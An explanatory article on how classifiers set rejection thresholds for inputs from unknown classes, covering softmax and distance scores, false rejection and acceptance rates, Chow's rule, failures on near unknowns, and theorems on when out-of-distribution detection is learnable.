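# Setting rejection thresholds for classifiers when no examples of the unknown classes are available

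## What does a rejection threshold do?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and the classes with labelled examples are its known classes. In use, the classifier may also receive unknowns, which are inputs from classes absent from the training data (unknown classes). A rejection threshold is a cut-off on a number that the system computes for each input. The system outputs a known class if the number is at or above the cut-off, and "unknown" if it is below.

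Such a cut-off matters wherever inputs can come from outside the list. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives two examples. A conversational agent sorts requests by what the user wants, but some requests fit none of its categories. A program that attributes texts to authors receives texts by writers it has no samples of. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) treats four types of epileptic seizure, each recorded in at least twelve people, as known classes, and four rarer types as unknown classes that the program should reject.

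### Scores

Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute one number, called a logit, for every known class and output the class with the largest logit. Some logit is always the largest, so the output is a known class whatever the input. A further step called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. The value for class k is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the logit of that class. Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and rabbits receives a photograph of a teapot and computes the logits 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Softmax turns these into about 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the output is "cat".

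To make rejection possible, developers give each input a numerical score, with higher values meaning that the input looks more like a known class. The simplest choice is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) used the largest logit instead in *Open-Set Recognition*. The two scores can rank inputs differently because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a largest softmax probability of 0.79, but their largest logits are 2 and 12.

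Other scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. A network's last internal layer represents each input as a list of numbers, called its features, and the average features of a class form that class's centre. The score can be the distance to the nearest centre, with its sign reversed. The usual version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. A density score comes from a separate model of the training data, which estimates how common similar inputs are. However, a high density doesn't prove that an input belongs to a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such models gave higher density to inputs from outside the training distribution than to inputs from inside it.

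None of these scores is the probability that an input belongs to a known class, even when it looks like one. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the largest softmax probability averaged 91%. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept at least four fifths of the noise images. The score was still useful, because real digits mostly scored higher than the noise. Each system therefore needs a threshold based on the scores it produces.

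### Two errors and one threshold

Two rates measure a threshold's errors. The false rejection rate is the share of known-class inputs that the system rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown-class inputs that it accepts and therefore labels wrongly. Neither rate counts an accepted dog that the classifier labels "cat", which is an ordinary classification error. The table shows invented scores for ten photographs sent to the cat, dog and rabbit classifier, and the results at three thresholds.

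| Photograph | Class | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | known | 0.98 | accept | accept | accept |
| Cat | known | 0.95 | accept | accept | accept |
| Fox | unknown | 0.91 | accept (error) | accept (error) | reject |
| Rabbit | known | 0.88 | accept | accept | reject (error) |
| Cat, half hidden | known | 0.80 | accept | accept | reject (error) |
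| Wolf | unknown | 0.72 | accept (error) | reject | reject |
| Dog, blurred | known | 0.64 | accept | reject (error) | reject (error) |
| Ferret | unknown | 0.55 | reject | reject | reject |
| Hamster | unknown | 0.41 | reject | reject | reject |
| Teapot | unknown | 0.36 | reject | reject | reject |
| **False rejection rate** | | | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| **False acceptance rate** | | | 40% | 20% | 0% |

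As the threshold rises, the false acceptance rate falls or stays the same, and the false rejection rate rises or stays the same. No threshold removes both errors here, because the fox scores higher than three of the known animals. The fox and the wolf are near unknowns, meaning they closely resemble a known class, while the teapot is a far unknown. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes accepting near unknowns with high confidence as a neglected failure of these systems.

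A better score can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. In *Which Dwarf Is This?*, Kargın (2026) used 1,691 photographs of 306 small bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, Poland, many of them nearly identical. Without a threshold, the program always returns the statue in its reference collection that best matches a new photograph, even when the photographed statue is not in the collection. To create unknowns, Kargın removed each statue from the collection in turn and then searched for it. The score was the similarity to the best match, and the threshold accepted 90% of the photographs whose statue was in the collection. It also accepted between 21.6% and 67.4% of the photographs whose statue was missing, depending on which of four image networks supplied the features. With one of these networks, DINOv2, the figure fell from 38.3% to 19.6% when Kargın replaced the score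 with the gap between the best and second-best statues, again accepting 90% of the known photographs.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare scores without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. The photographs in the table form 25 pairs of one known and one unknown, and the known one scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. A score unrelated to whether an input is known would give 0.5, and a score that ranked every known input above every unknown one would give 1.

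FPR95 is the false acceptance rate at the threshold that lets through 95% of known test inputs. The table has only five known photographs, so the threshold must let through all five, which puts it at 0.64 and gives an FPR95 of 40%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports both AUROC and FPR95 for a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, with pictures from another collection as unknowns. The largest softmax probability ordered 95.3% of known-unknown pairs correctly (its AUROC) but still let through 34.7% of the unknowns at the FPR95 threshold. Both measures need a set of test unknowns and can change when that set does.

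The meaning of "false positive rate" (FPR) depends on whether a paper counts known or unknown inputs as the positives. Liang and colleagues count known inputs as positives, so their FPR is the share of unknown inputs accepted. In papers that count unknown inputs as positives, FPR is the share of known inputs rejected.

### Three tasks that use a threshold

Three lines of research use thresholds on a score, but they define a correct rejection differently. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the system cannot reliably tell which known class is right, from novelty rejection, where the input differs too much from anything in training. Ambiguity can persist however much data developers collect, because two classes may overlap in the available features.

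The classic treatment of ambiguity is Chow's rule, from *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct label and c for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability p, choosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If an input is a dog with probability 0.7, labelling it a dog has an expected loss of 0.3 and rejecting it has a loss of 0.2, so the system should reject it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) adds that the exact probability is often unnecessary. With c = 0.2, for example, the system accepts the label whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

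Chow's rule gives an exact threshold, but only on the assumption that every input belongs to a known class. If the known classes are cat, dog and rabbit, their probabilities add up to one, which leaves none for a fox. For this reason, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing the reject option with the handling of unknown classes. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, illustrate the difference with a classifier that draws a line between bicycles and aeroplanes and treats distance from the line as confidence. It labels an unknown object far out on the aeroplane side "aeroplane" with very high confidence, although the object is nowhere near the aeroplanes in the training data.

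Out-of-distribution detection instead checks whether an input comes from the distribution that produced the training data. In the broadest sense, a new drawing style or camera counts as out-of-distribution even if the class is familiar. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most researchers in the field focus on new classes and expect the classifier to handle changes in style. A typical test treats one image collection as known and other collections, which share no classes with it, as unknown.

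Open-set recognition requires a system to classify inputs from known classes correctly and to reject inputs from unknown ones. Vaze and colleagues formalise this as two outputs: probabilities over the known classes, given that the input belongs to one of them, and a score for whether it does. Tests usually split one dataset by class, for instance treating six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. Yang and colleagues regard this as the same problem as detecting new classes in out-of-distribution research, except that open-set work typically tests differently and discourages the use of extra training data.

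For example, a classifier might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show either animal, the classifier should reject it under Chow's rule, but an open-set test counts that as a false rejection because the animal belongs to a known class. A detector meant to catch every change in the data should flag a clear drawing of a cat, whereas an open-set classifier should label it a cat. An open-set classifier should reject a sharp photograph of a fox, but Chow's rule does not define a correct answer for it.

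One formula can cover both reasons for rejecting. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, asked what the best decision would be if the distributions of known and unknown inputs were both fully understood. With the costs above, their answer is to reject an input x when

r(x) + d · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > c.

Here r(x) is the probability that the most likely known label is wrong if the input belongs to a known class, and c is again the cost of rejecting a known input. The extra cost of accepting an unknown rather than rejecting it is d, and π is the share of inputs in use that belong to unknown classes. The ratio g(x) is how common such an input is among unknowns divided by how common it is among known inputs. With c = 0.2, d = 1, π = 0.1 and r(x) = 0.05, the left side is about 0.16 if the input is equally common in both groups, so the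 system should accept. If the input is three times as common among unknowns, the left side is about 0.38 and the system should reject. When π is zero, the middle term disappears and Chow's rule remains.

### What can be measured beforehand

The formula requires the distribution of the unknowns and their share, and developers rarely have either. How much they know depends on whether anyone foresaw the unknowns. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Its developers could collect selfies in advance and either train the classifier to put them in an extra class called "other" or check how many of them a given threshold lets through. They cannot do this for a kind of picture that nobody foresaw.

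Geng and colleagues call classes of collected negative examples "known unknowns" and classes about which training offers no information "unknown unknowns". In their illustration, the known classes are the handwritten digits 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the known unknowns are five letters of the alphabet, and the unknown unknowns are the remaining digits. A developer can measure how often a threshold accepts the letters, but that rate may not hold for 7s, which may look far more like 1s than most letters do. Collected examples can still serve as stand-in unknowns, meaning data used in place of the real unknowns to set the threshold, but the result depends on how well they resemble what arrives later.

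The false rejection rate is much easier to estimate, because doing so requires only known-class examples. Developers keep some of these out of training as a calibration set, used only to set the threshold. If they have 1,000 calibration examples and place the threshold so that 50 score below it, the system should reject about 5% of known inputs in use, as long as those inputs resemble the calibration set. Developers set the seizure classifier's threshold this way, using recordings of known seizure types from people held out of training.

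We can't make such an estimate of the false acceptance rate without examples of unknowns. Without the five unknown photographs in the table, the other five scores would still show that a threshold of 0.60 rejects no known animals and a threshold of 0.75 rejects a fifth of them, but the false acceptance rate at either threshold could be anything from zero to 100%.

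## Why does a threshold tuned on known classes misjudge new ones?

### Tuning for accuracy

Developers usually choose a classifier's settings by trying several values on held-out examples and keeping the one that gives the highest accuracy. This doesn't work for a rejection threshold if every held-out example belongs to a known class, because "unknown" is then always a wrong answer. Raising the threshold lowers accuracy when it rejects correctly classified examples, and it never improves accuracy, because rejecting a misclassified example only replaces one error with another. A threshold low enough to accept everything therefore always gives accuracy at least as high as any other.

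Suppose the cat, dog and rabbit classifier labels all five known photographs in the earlier table correctly. Its accuracy on them is 40% at a threshold of 0.93, 80% at 0.75, and 100% at both 0.60 and zero. If the classifier mistook the blurred dog for a cat, every threshold from zero up to 0.80 would give 80%. Rejecting the blurred dog would then leave accuracy unchanged, so tuning for accuracy would not favour rejecting it. In a calibration set of thousands, some correctly labelled input usually has a very low score, and accuracy starts to fall once the threshold rises above that score.

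Chow's rule avoids this result by penalizing a rejection less than a wrong label, but the threshold then depends on how often the classifier confuses known classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a rejection, rejecting the 50 lowest-scoring calibration inputs adds a penalty of 10, which is worthwhile only if the classifier mislabels more than 10 of them. If developers improve the classifier so that it mislabels only 8, the tuned threshold drops and the system accepts all 50, along with any unknowns that score in the same range.

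### Fixing the share of known inputs rejected

Developers can instead use the calibration method described earlier and set the threshold at a quantile of the known scores. At the 5% quantile, for example, 5% of the known scores fall below the threshold. The same threshold can give very different false acceptance rates.

Suppose the scores of known inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. In any normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold is 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. Suppose the scores of unknowns are also normal with standard deviation 1, but with a different mean m. The false acceptance rate is then

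1 − Φ(1.355 − m),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. The table gives the results for four values of m.

| Unknowns | Mean score m | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 5% | 9% | 0.98 |
| Intermediate | 1 | 5% | 36% | 0.92 |
| Near | 2 | 5% | 74% | 0.76 |
| Same scores as known inputs | 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.50 |

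A developer who has only scores from known classes would compute the same threshold in all four cases. If half of the unknowns were far and half near, the system would accept about 41% of them.

Choosing a different quantile doesn't solve the problem. To accept only 9% of the near unknowns, the threshold would have to be 3.355, which would reject 64% of known inputs. To reject only 1% of known inputs, the developer would set the threshold at 0.674, and the system would accept 25% of the far unknowns and 91% of the near ones.

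The gap can be even wider on real data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance on six image collections, using features from the DINOv2 network without further training. The near unknowns came from the same domain as the known classes, while the far unknowns were a different kind of image.

| Known images | FPR95, far unknowns | FPR95, near unknowns |
|---|---|---|
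| Colon tissue | 0.35% | 100% |
| Other tissue | under 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Satellite images | 0.19% | 65.1% |
| Fashion items | 0.95% | 63.3% |
| Food | 0.67% | 89.3% |
| Rocks | 7.2% | 87.1% |

The paper attributes the complete failure on colon tissue to texture that all the tissue types share. The features identify an image as a tissue sample but contain almost no information about the type of tissue.

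*From Flows to Functions* (2025) describes a similar split within a single set of unknowns. Its system identifies internet-connected devices, such as cameras, by comparing their network traffic with stored fingerprints. The threshold was three standard deviations below the mean similarity of known devices to their own fingerprints. When 22 unseen types of device joined the network, the system rejected ten of them more than 99% of the time and three others more than half the time, but it often accepted the remaining nine. About 80% of the accepted inputs received one of two known labels. For one of these, a camera, precision (the share of inputs given a label that belong to it) fell by as much as 0.90. An average false acceptance rate can therefore hide the fact that one known class's label is usually wrong.

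### Doubt between known classes is not novelty

How far unknowns score below known inputs depends on what the score measures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that scores from an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. A softmax probability reflects how well an input fits one known class compared with the others. Training doesn't require the classifier to recognize when an input belongs to none of them. A network that learns to separate cars from trucks needs only the features that differ between them. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network can label it "truck" with high confidence.

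In one experiment, a small network trained on photographs of cars and trucks was shown photographs of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence it had in real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated those dogs from real trucks.

Measuring distance between features can fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a larger network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

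To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, the authors took four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained a second, linear classifier to separate the features of known images from those of unknown ones. This classifier was trained on unknown examples, which a real detector would not have, but it still could not fully separate the harder unknowns. The authors treat the remaining error as irreducible for any score based on those features, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better. In a further test with much larger networks, the error shrank only slowly. The largest network, trained on images from across the internet, still had an error above 5% on the hardest set.

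Even when the features contain the information needed to detect unknowns, developers may not know which features to use. Li and colleagues used the unknown images themselves to find the directions in feature space that were most useful for detecting them. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to these directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unknowns made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them without knowing what the unknowns will be.

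Known inputs can also cause errors if they are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to give them. In a comparison of only these photographs with a set of unknowns, the AUROC was around 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem in networks trained on data with some wrong labels. Such a network can be accurate overall but still misclassify a group of known inputs with low confidence, and the scores of these inputs overlap with those of unknowns.

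Across 14 networks and three collections of unknowns, the FPR95 of the largest softmax probability averaged 66.5%, with individual results from 44.8% at best to 83.2% at worst. Li and colleagues also tested a language model and found an FPR95 of about 95% on one collection of sentence pairs. That result is weak evidence about unknown classes, because those pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data and differ only in their source, so an open-set classifier should accept them.

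Density scores don't depend on a classifier, but Li and colleagues argue that they still don't measure novelty. In one of their examples, each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknowns follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An input at −3 is rarer among known inputs than an input at 2, so a threshold on density would reject −3 before 2. Yet −3 is about 3,000 times as common among known inputs as among unknowns, while 2 is about seven times as common among unknowns as among known inputs. The right decision depends on the ratio of the two densities, g(x) in the earlier formula, and known data can be used to estimate only the density of known inputs.

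The best reply to the critique is that a score can be useful without measuring novelty directly, as long as known inputs tend to score higher than unknown ones. *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), published before the critique, compared detection with and without the labels of the known classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using the labels improved AUROC by 12.3% for near unknowns and 6.06% for far ones. Learning to tell known classes apart therefore produces some features that help to reject new ones. In this test, the benefit was larger for near unknowns, where the critique would lead us to expect the most trouble.

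The smaller logits may also contain information that the largest one lacks. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) proves that unknowns can have a high top logit and still differ from known inputs in the pattern of their other logits. For example, a photograph of a cat might also produce fairly high logits for related animals, while an unknown object with only a few cat-like details would not. The proof assumes that unknowns lack the characteristics shared by related classes, but an unknown fox might well have them if the known classes include cats and dogs.

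Some softmax results are much better than the critique's average. In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones, and chose unknown species that looked similar to known ones. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an FPR95 of 19.2% for the African classifier and 28.9% for the Swedish one. Both classifiers used features from BioCLIP 2, a network already trained on images of a very wide range of species. This fits Li and colleagues' own concession that training on many classes beforehand generally improves detection, especially if some of them resemble the unknowns.

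Benchmarks can also exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test of near unknowns counted a class from the training data as unknown. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents its finding as a complement to the critique, since a flawed test set can be repaired, unlike missing information in the features.

Another response is to change what counts as a mistake. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that a reliable system should give low confidence both to unknowns and to known inputs it would mislabel, and that researchers should evaluate the two together. On this view, rejecting an ambiguous photograph of a known class may be the right decision. That answers the objection about such inputs, but it doesn't help with dogs that the network confidently labels as trucks. Li, Sha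 and colleagues also found that methods designed to detect unknowns gave clear gains on far unknowns but only marginal gains on near ones.

The replies show that Li and colleagues go too far in calling the whole approach "fundamentally flawed". Classifier scores often rank known inputs above unknown ones. But the gap between the two sets of scores varies widely across networks and kinds of unknowns, and the errors at any threshold depend on that gap.

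### High scores far from the training data

Inputs completely unlike the training data often don't receive low softmax probabilities, partly because of how networks compute logits. In many common networks, once an input moves far enough in one direction, the logits and the gaps between them change in proportion to the distance. Logits of (1, 0.5, 0) give a largest softmax probability of 0.51. If all three become ten times as large, the probability rises to 0.99, although the input has only moved further from anything in training. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects earlier warnings about softmax, including the conclusion by Hein and colleagues (2019) that softmax output cannot identify inputs far from the training data. In practice, unknowns don't always have larger logits, and some methods use the size of their features as a signal.

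Training on a narrow range of images can also cause this failure. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans or satellite pictures. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of known medical images, networks trained on such images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits (an FPR95 of 53%), even though people can easily tell digits from scans.

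The paper's explanation is that the network discards whatever doesn't help it choose a label. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help the network tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a network which keeps only the information needed for its labels retains nothing about the kind of image, if the kind of image is statistically independent of the features that determine the class. Real networks don't discard information so completely, so the paper predicts a partial loss.

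Their experiments also show that the problem is hard to fix. When they took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on each narrow collection, its FPR95 was 38.9% for unknowns from other domains and 61.8% for unknown classes from the same domain. When they used a pretrained network with no further training and scored each image by its distance to the nearest training images, the figures were 0.9% and 79.7%. This network could recognise a different kind of image but had not learned the distinctions between classes within the collection.

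High confidence on unknowns also occurs outside neural networks and images. In *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026) used Random Forest and XGBoost, two methods based on decision trees, to classify encrypted traffic from four anonymity networks by the service that produced it, such as email, video or file transfer. In each run they left one service out of training and added its traffic only in the final test, so they had to choose the threshold on the largest class probability without seeing that traffic.

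The table shows the results for XGBoost. Macro-F1 is the average, over classes, of a score that combines the share of a class's inputs the system labels correctly with the share of its labels for that class that are correct.

| Anonymity network | Macro-F1, known services only | With an unknown service, no rejection | With an unknown service and a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | 78.5% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
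| I2P | 88.8% | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| FreeNet | 95.9% | 63.6% | 66.3% |
| ZeroNet | 89.8% | 66.4% | 69.6% |

The threshold recovered 8.5 percentage points on Tor and at most 3.2 on the other networks. The difference may come from how confident the classifier was about unknown services. When video was the unknown service on FreeNet, the classifier labelled 88.1% of it as web browsing, with a mean confidence of 97.95%. On I2P, it labelled 83.4% of unknown peer-to-peer traffic as file transfer, with a mean confidence of 92.9%. On Tor, the median confidence was 96.8% for known services and 68.1% for unknown ones, so a threshold could be set between them.

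These unknowns closely resembled known services, so the results don't show what happens far from the training data. They do show that good performance on known classes is no evidence of good rejection, since FreeNet had the highest score before the unknown service appeared. *FLINT* (2026) found the same with a softmax threshold, in a system that uses 5G radio signals to infer which of three families of neural network a group of devices is training. Macro-F1 on the accepted known inputs was 0.909, but the threshold rejected only 11.1% of the unknowns.

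### Scores on the training data are too high

A threshold can also miss its target for known inputs if developers compute it from the classifier's training examples. Training raises the logit of the correct class on those examples, so their scores tend to be higher than those of fresh inputs from the same classes. The 5% quantile of the training scores is then too high, and the deployed system rejects more than 5% of known inputs.

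Suppose again that scores for fresh known inputs have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but that scores for the training examples have mean 3.5 and the same standard deviation. The 5% quantile of the training scores is 1.855, and a threshold there rejects about 13% of fresh known inputs. If the network fits its training data so closely that the training scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the quantile rises to about 2.68 and the system rejects 37% of fresh known inputs. The higher threshold also lets through fewer unknowns, but the developer asked for a false rejection rate of 5% and could not tell from the training scores that the real rate was several times higher.

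Scores based on distance have the same bias. The centre of a class is the mean of its training features, so training examples lie closer to it on average than new examples do. With a nearest-neighbour score, a training image may be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. Yang, Kar and colleagues set one of their thresholds so that 99% of the training images passed. The bias is probably small there, because their pretrained network had not been fitted to those images and they measured distance using 50 neighbours, so one extra match makes little difference.

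A separate calibration set removes the bias only if developers use it for nothing else. Huo and colleagues, for example, calculate their class centres from validation images rather than training images. Those validation images will lie closer to the centres than new images, so a threshold on the distance should be set with a third group of images, used neither to train the classifier nor to calculate the centres.

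## Can known data alone ever guarantee that unknown classes are caught?

Known data alone cannot guarantee that a classifier will catch unknown classes. The same known examples are compatible with many kinds of unknowns, and the best threshold depends on which kind appears. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the unknowns, and several theorems show which assumptions are sufficient.

### One set of known scores, two best thresholds

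In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, known inputs are centred on 3 and unknowns on either 0 or 2. If false rejections and false acceptances count equally, the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.5 for unknowns centred on 0 and 2.5 for unknowns centred on 2. The table shows the average of the two error rates.

| Threshold | Average error if unknowns centre on 0 | Average error if unknowns centre on 2 |
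|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 9.1% | 32.9% |
| 2.5 | 15.7% | 30.9% |

Known scores don't show which column applies. Any single threshold is at least two percentage points worse than the best threshold for at least one of the two cases, and more known data cannot shrink that gap.

### What a guarantee would require

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument from two cases to whole families of cases. Each case, called a domain, consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknowns and the share of inputs that are unknown. The developer chooses from a set of rules, such as all those that one type of network can produce with a given score and threshold. The risk R(h) of a rule h is its expected loss on the mixture of known and unknown inputs it receives in use.

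Detection is learnable for a family of domains if some algorithm, using only n labelled known examples, returns a rule ĥ that satisfies

E[R(ĥ)] − min R(h) ≤ ε(n)

in every domain of the family. The minimum is over the available rules, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. Learnability therefore concerns the gap to the best available rule, which may itself be poor. In the example with unknowns centred on 2, even the best threshold has an average error of 30.9%.

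### Why overlap rules out a guarantee

An unknown share of unknowns is enough to prevent learning, even if the developer knows exactly what the unknowns look like. Let R_in and R_out be a rule's expected loss on known and unknown inputs, and let π be the share of unknowns. Fang and colleagues prove that if both distributions are fixed and only π can vary, detection is learnable exactly when

min [(1 − π)·R_in + π·R_out] = (1 − π)·min R_in + π·min R_out

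for every π from zero up to, but not including, one. The right side may use one rule for known inputs and another for unknowns, while the left side must use the same rule for both. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can be as good as possible, or very nearly so, on both kinds of input.

Overlapping scores break this condition. If there is only one known class, the only possible errors are false rejections and false acceptances. Accepting everything then gives no loss on known inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on unknowns, so the right side is zero. With unknowns centred on 0 and π = 0.5, the left side is 6.7%. The best threshold would be about 0.8 if a tenth of inputs were unknown and 2.2 if nine tenths were, and known examples don't show which is true.

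If the family contains every possible domain, detection is not learnable for any set of rules containing two that disagree about whether to reject some input. For example, suppose one rule gives a blurred photograph a known label and another rejects it, and the known and unknown distributions both produce only this photograph. If the known label is correct, accepting is right for every known input and wrong for every unknown one, so the better choice depends entirely on the share of unknowns.

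Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty extends beyond choosing a threshold. Suppose two photographs both occur among known inputs, and the available scores can rank them in either order. If the unknowns are all copies of one photograph, the best score ranks the other higher. Known data cannot show which photograph the unknowns will copy, and therefore cannot determine which score to use.

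### The part of the best rule that needs unknown data

The earlier cost formula from Franc and colleagues needs the share of unknowns as well as r(x), the risk of a wrong label on a known input, and g(x), the ratio of unknown to known density. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, remove the share by stating the problem differently. The developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and the smallest share a of known inputs that the system must accept. Subject to that limit, the system should minimise

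(1 − w) × (error rate on accepted known inputs) + w × (false acceptance rate).

Written so that higher values mean more like a known class, the best score is

s(x) = −r(x) − [w·a/(1 − w)]·g(x).

The system accepts inputs that score above a threshold and may have to accept a random fraction of those exactly on it.

The density of unknowns, the numerator of g(x), is the only part of this rule that requires information about the unknown classes. Labelled examples of the known classes give an estimate of r(x), and the developer chooses w and a. Once the score is fixed, its threshold is a quantile of the known scores, because the best rule never needs to accept more than the share a.

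The missing part, g(x), can reverse the order in which the system should reject inputs. Let w = 0.5 and a = 0.95, so that the multiplier of g(x) is 0.95. A sharp photograph of a fox-like dog has r = 0.02, and a blurred photograph that could show a dog or a cat has r = 0.40. If the unknowns are foxes, g might be 0.5 for the sharp photograph and 0.05 for the blurred one. Their scores are then about −0.50 and −0.45, so the system should reject the sharp one first. If the unknowns are teapots, g is close to zero for both photographs. Their scores are then about −0.02 and −0.40, so the system should reject the blurred one first.

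More generally, Theorem 3 of *SCOD* shows that no algorithm using only known data can guarantee a rule close to the best one for every pair of known and unknown distributions, unless all the available rules accept and reject the same inputs. The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the problem that Fang and colleagues proved unlearnable. Knowing the share of unknowns would not help, because the problem does not depend on it.

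Experiments with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones indicate how much the missing density matters. Franc and colleagues set w to 0.5 and averaged the error over all values of a. When the unknowns were 980 related categories outside those classes, the largest softmax probability gave an error of 17.4%, and adding a ratio learned from examples of the same unknowns reduced it to 6.1%. When the unknowns were photographs of plants, the same addition reduced the error from 9.3% to 4.4%. The researchers also learn the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected in use, which again requires more than known data.

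### Removing the overlap is not enough

Even if no input can be both known and unknown, known data may not be enough to find a rule that makes no rejection errors. Such a rule exists under this assumption because the known and unknown distributions have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is roughly the set of inputs it can produce.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for the family of all domains with disjoint supports if the available rules meet three conditions: each input is rejected by at least one rule, there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept, and the rules have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of acceptance and rejection. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

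In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection remains impossible even with no restriction on the rules. Their proof compares two cases. In one, known inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, almost all of them do, but none fall in a tiny gap, and every unknown falls at one point inside that gap. For any sample size, the gap can be made narrow enough that a sample will almost certainly look the same in both cases.

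Suppose an algorithm accepts a typical unseen point with probability q. If there is a gap, accepting the unknowns adds πq to the expected error. If there is none, rejecting known inputs adds (1 − π)(1 − q). Changing q to reduce one of these increases the other, and both equal π(1 − π) when q = 1 − π. Every algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least π(1 − π) in some domain. When half of the inputs are unknown, this minimum is 25%, even though a perfect rule exists in every domain.

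The same construction refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They had conjectured that detection is learnable if the rules are simple enough for ordinary learning and, in each domain, one of them is nearly best on both known and unknown inputs. In the counterexample, each rule accepts the whole interval except one point. These rules have a VC dimension of only 1, but a learner cannot tell from known data which point to leave out.

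### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two strengths of guarantee. Under uniform learnability, the developer can calculate in advance how many known examples are enough for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops and reaches that accuracy with high probability, but the number of examples it needs depends on the true distribution, so the developer can't calculate a limit in advance. The table gives their results for inputs described by two or more numbers.

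| Assumption | Non-uniform guarantee? | Uniform guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the known region's diameter has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, and the density of known or unknown inputs changes gradually | Yes | If the known region's diameter has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports and a convex known region | No | No |
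| Disjoint supports, a convex known region, and known inputs that have a density | Yes | No, even with a limit on diameter |

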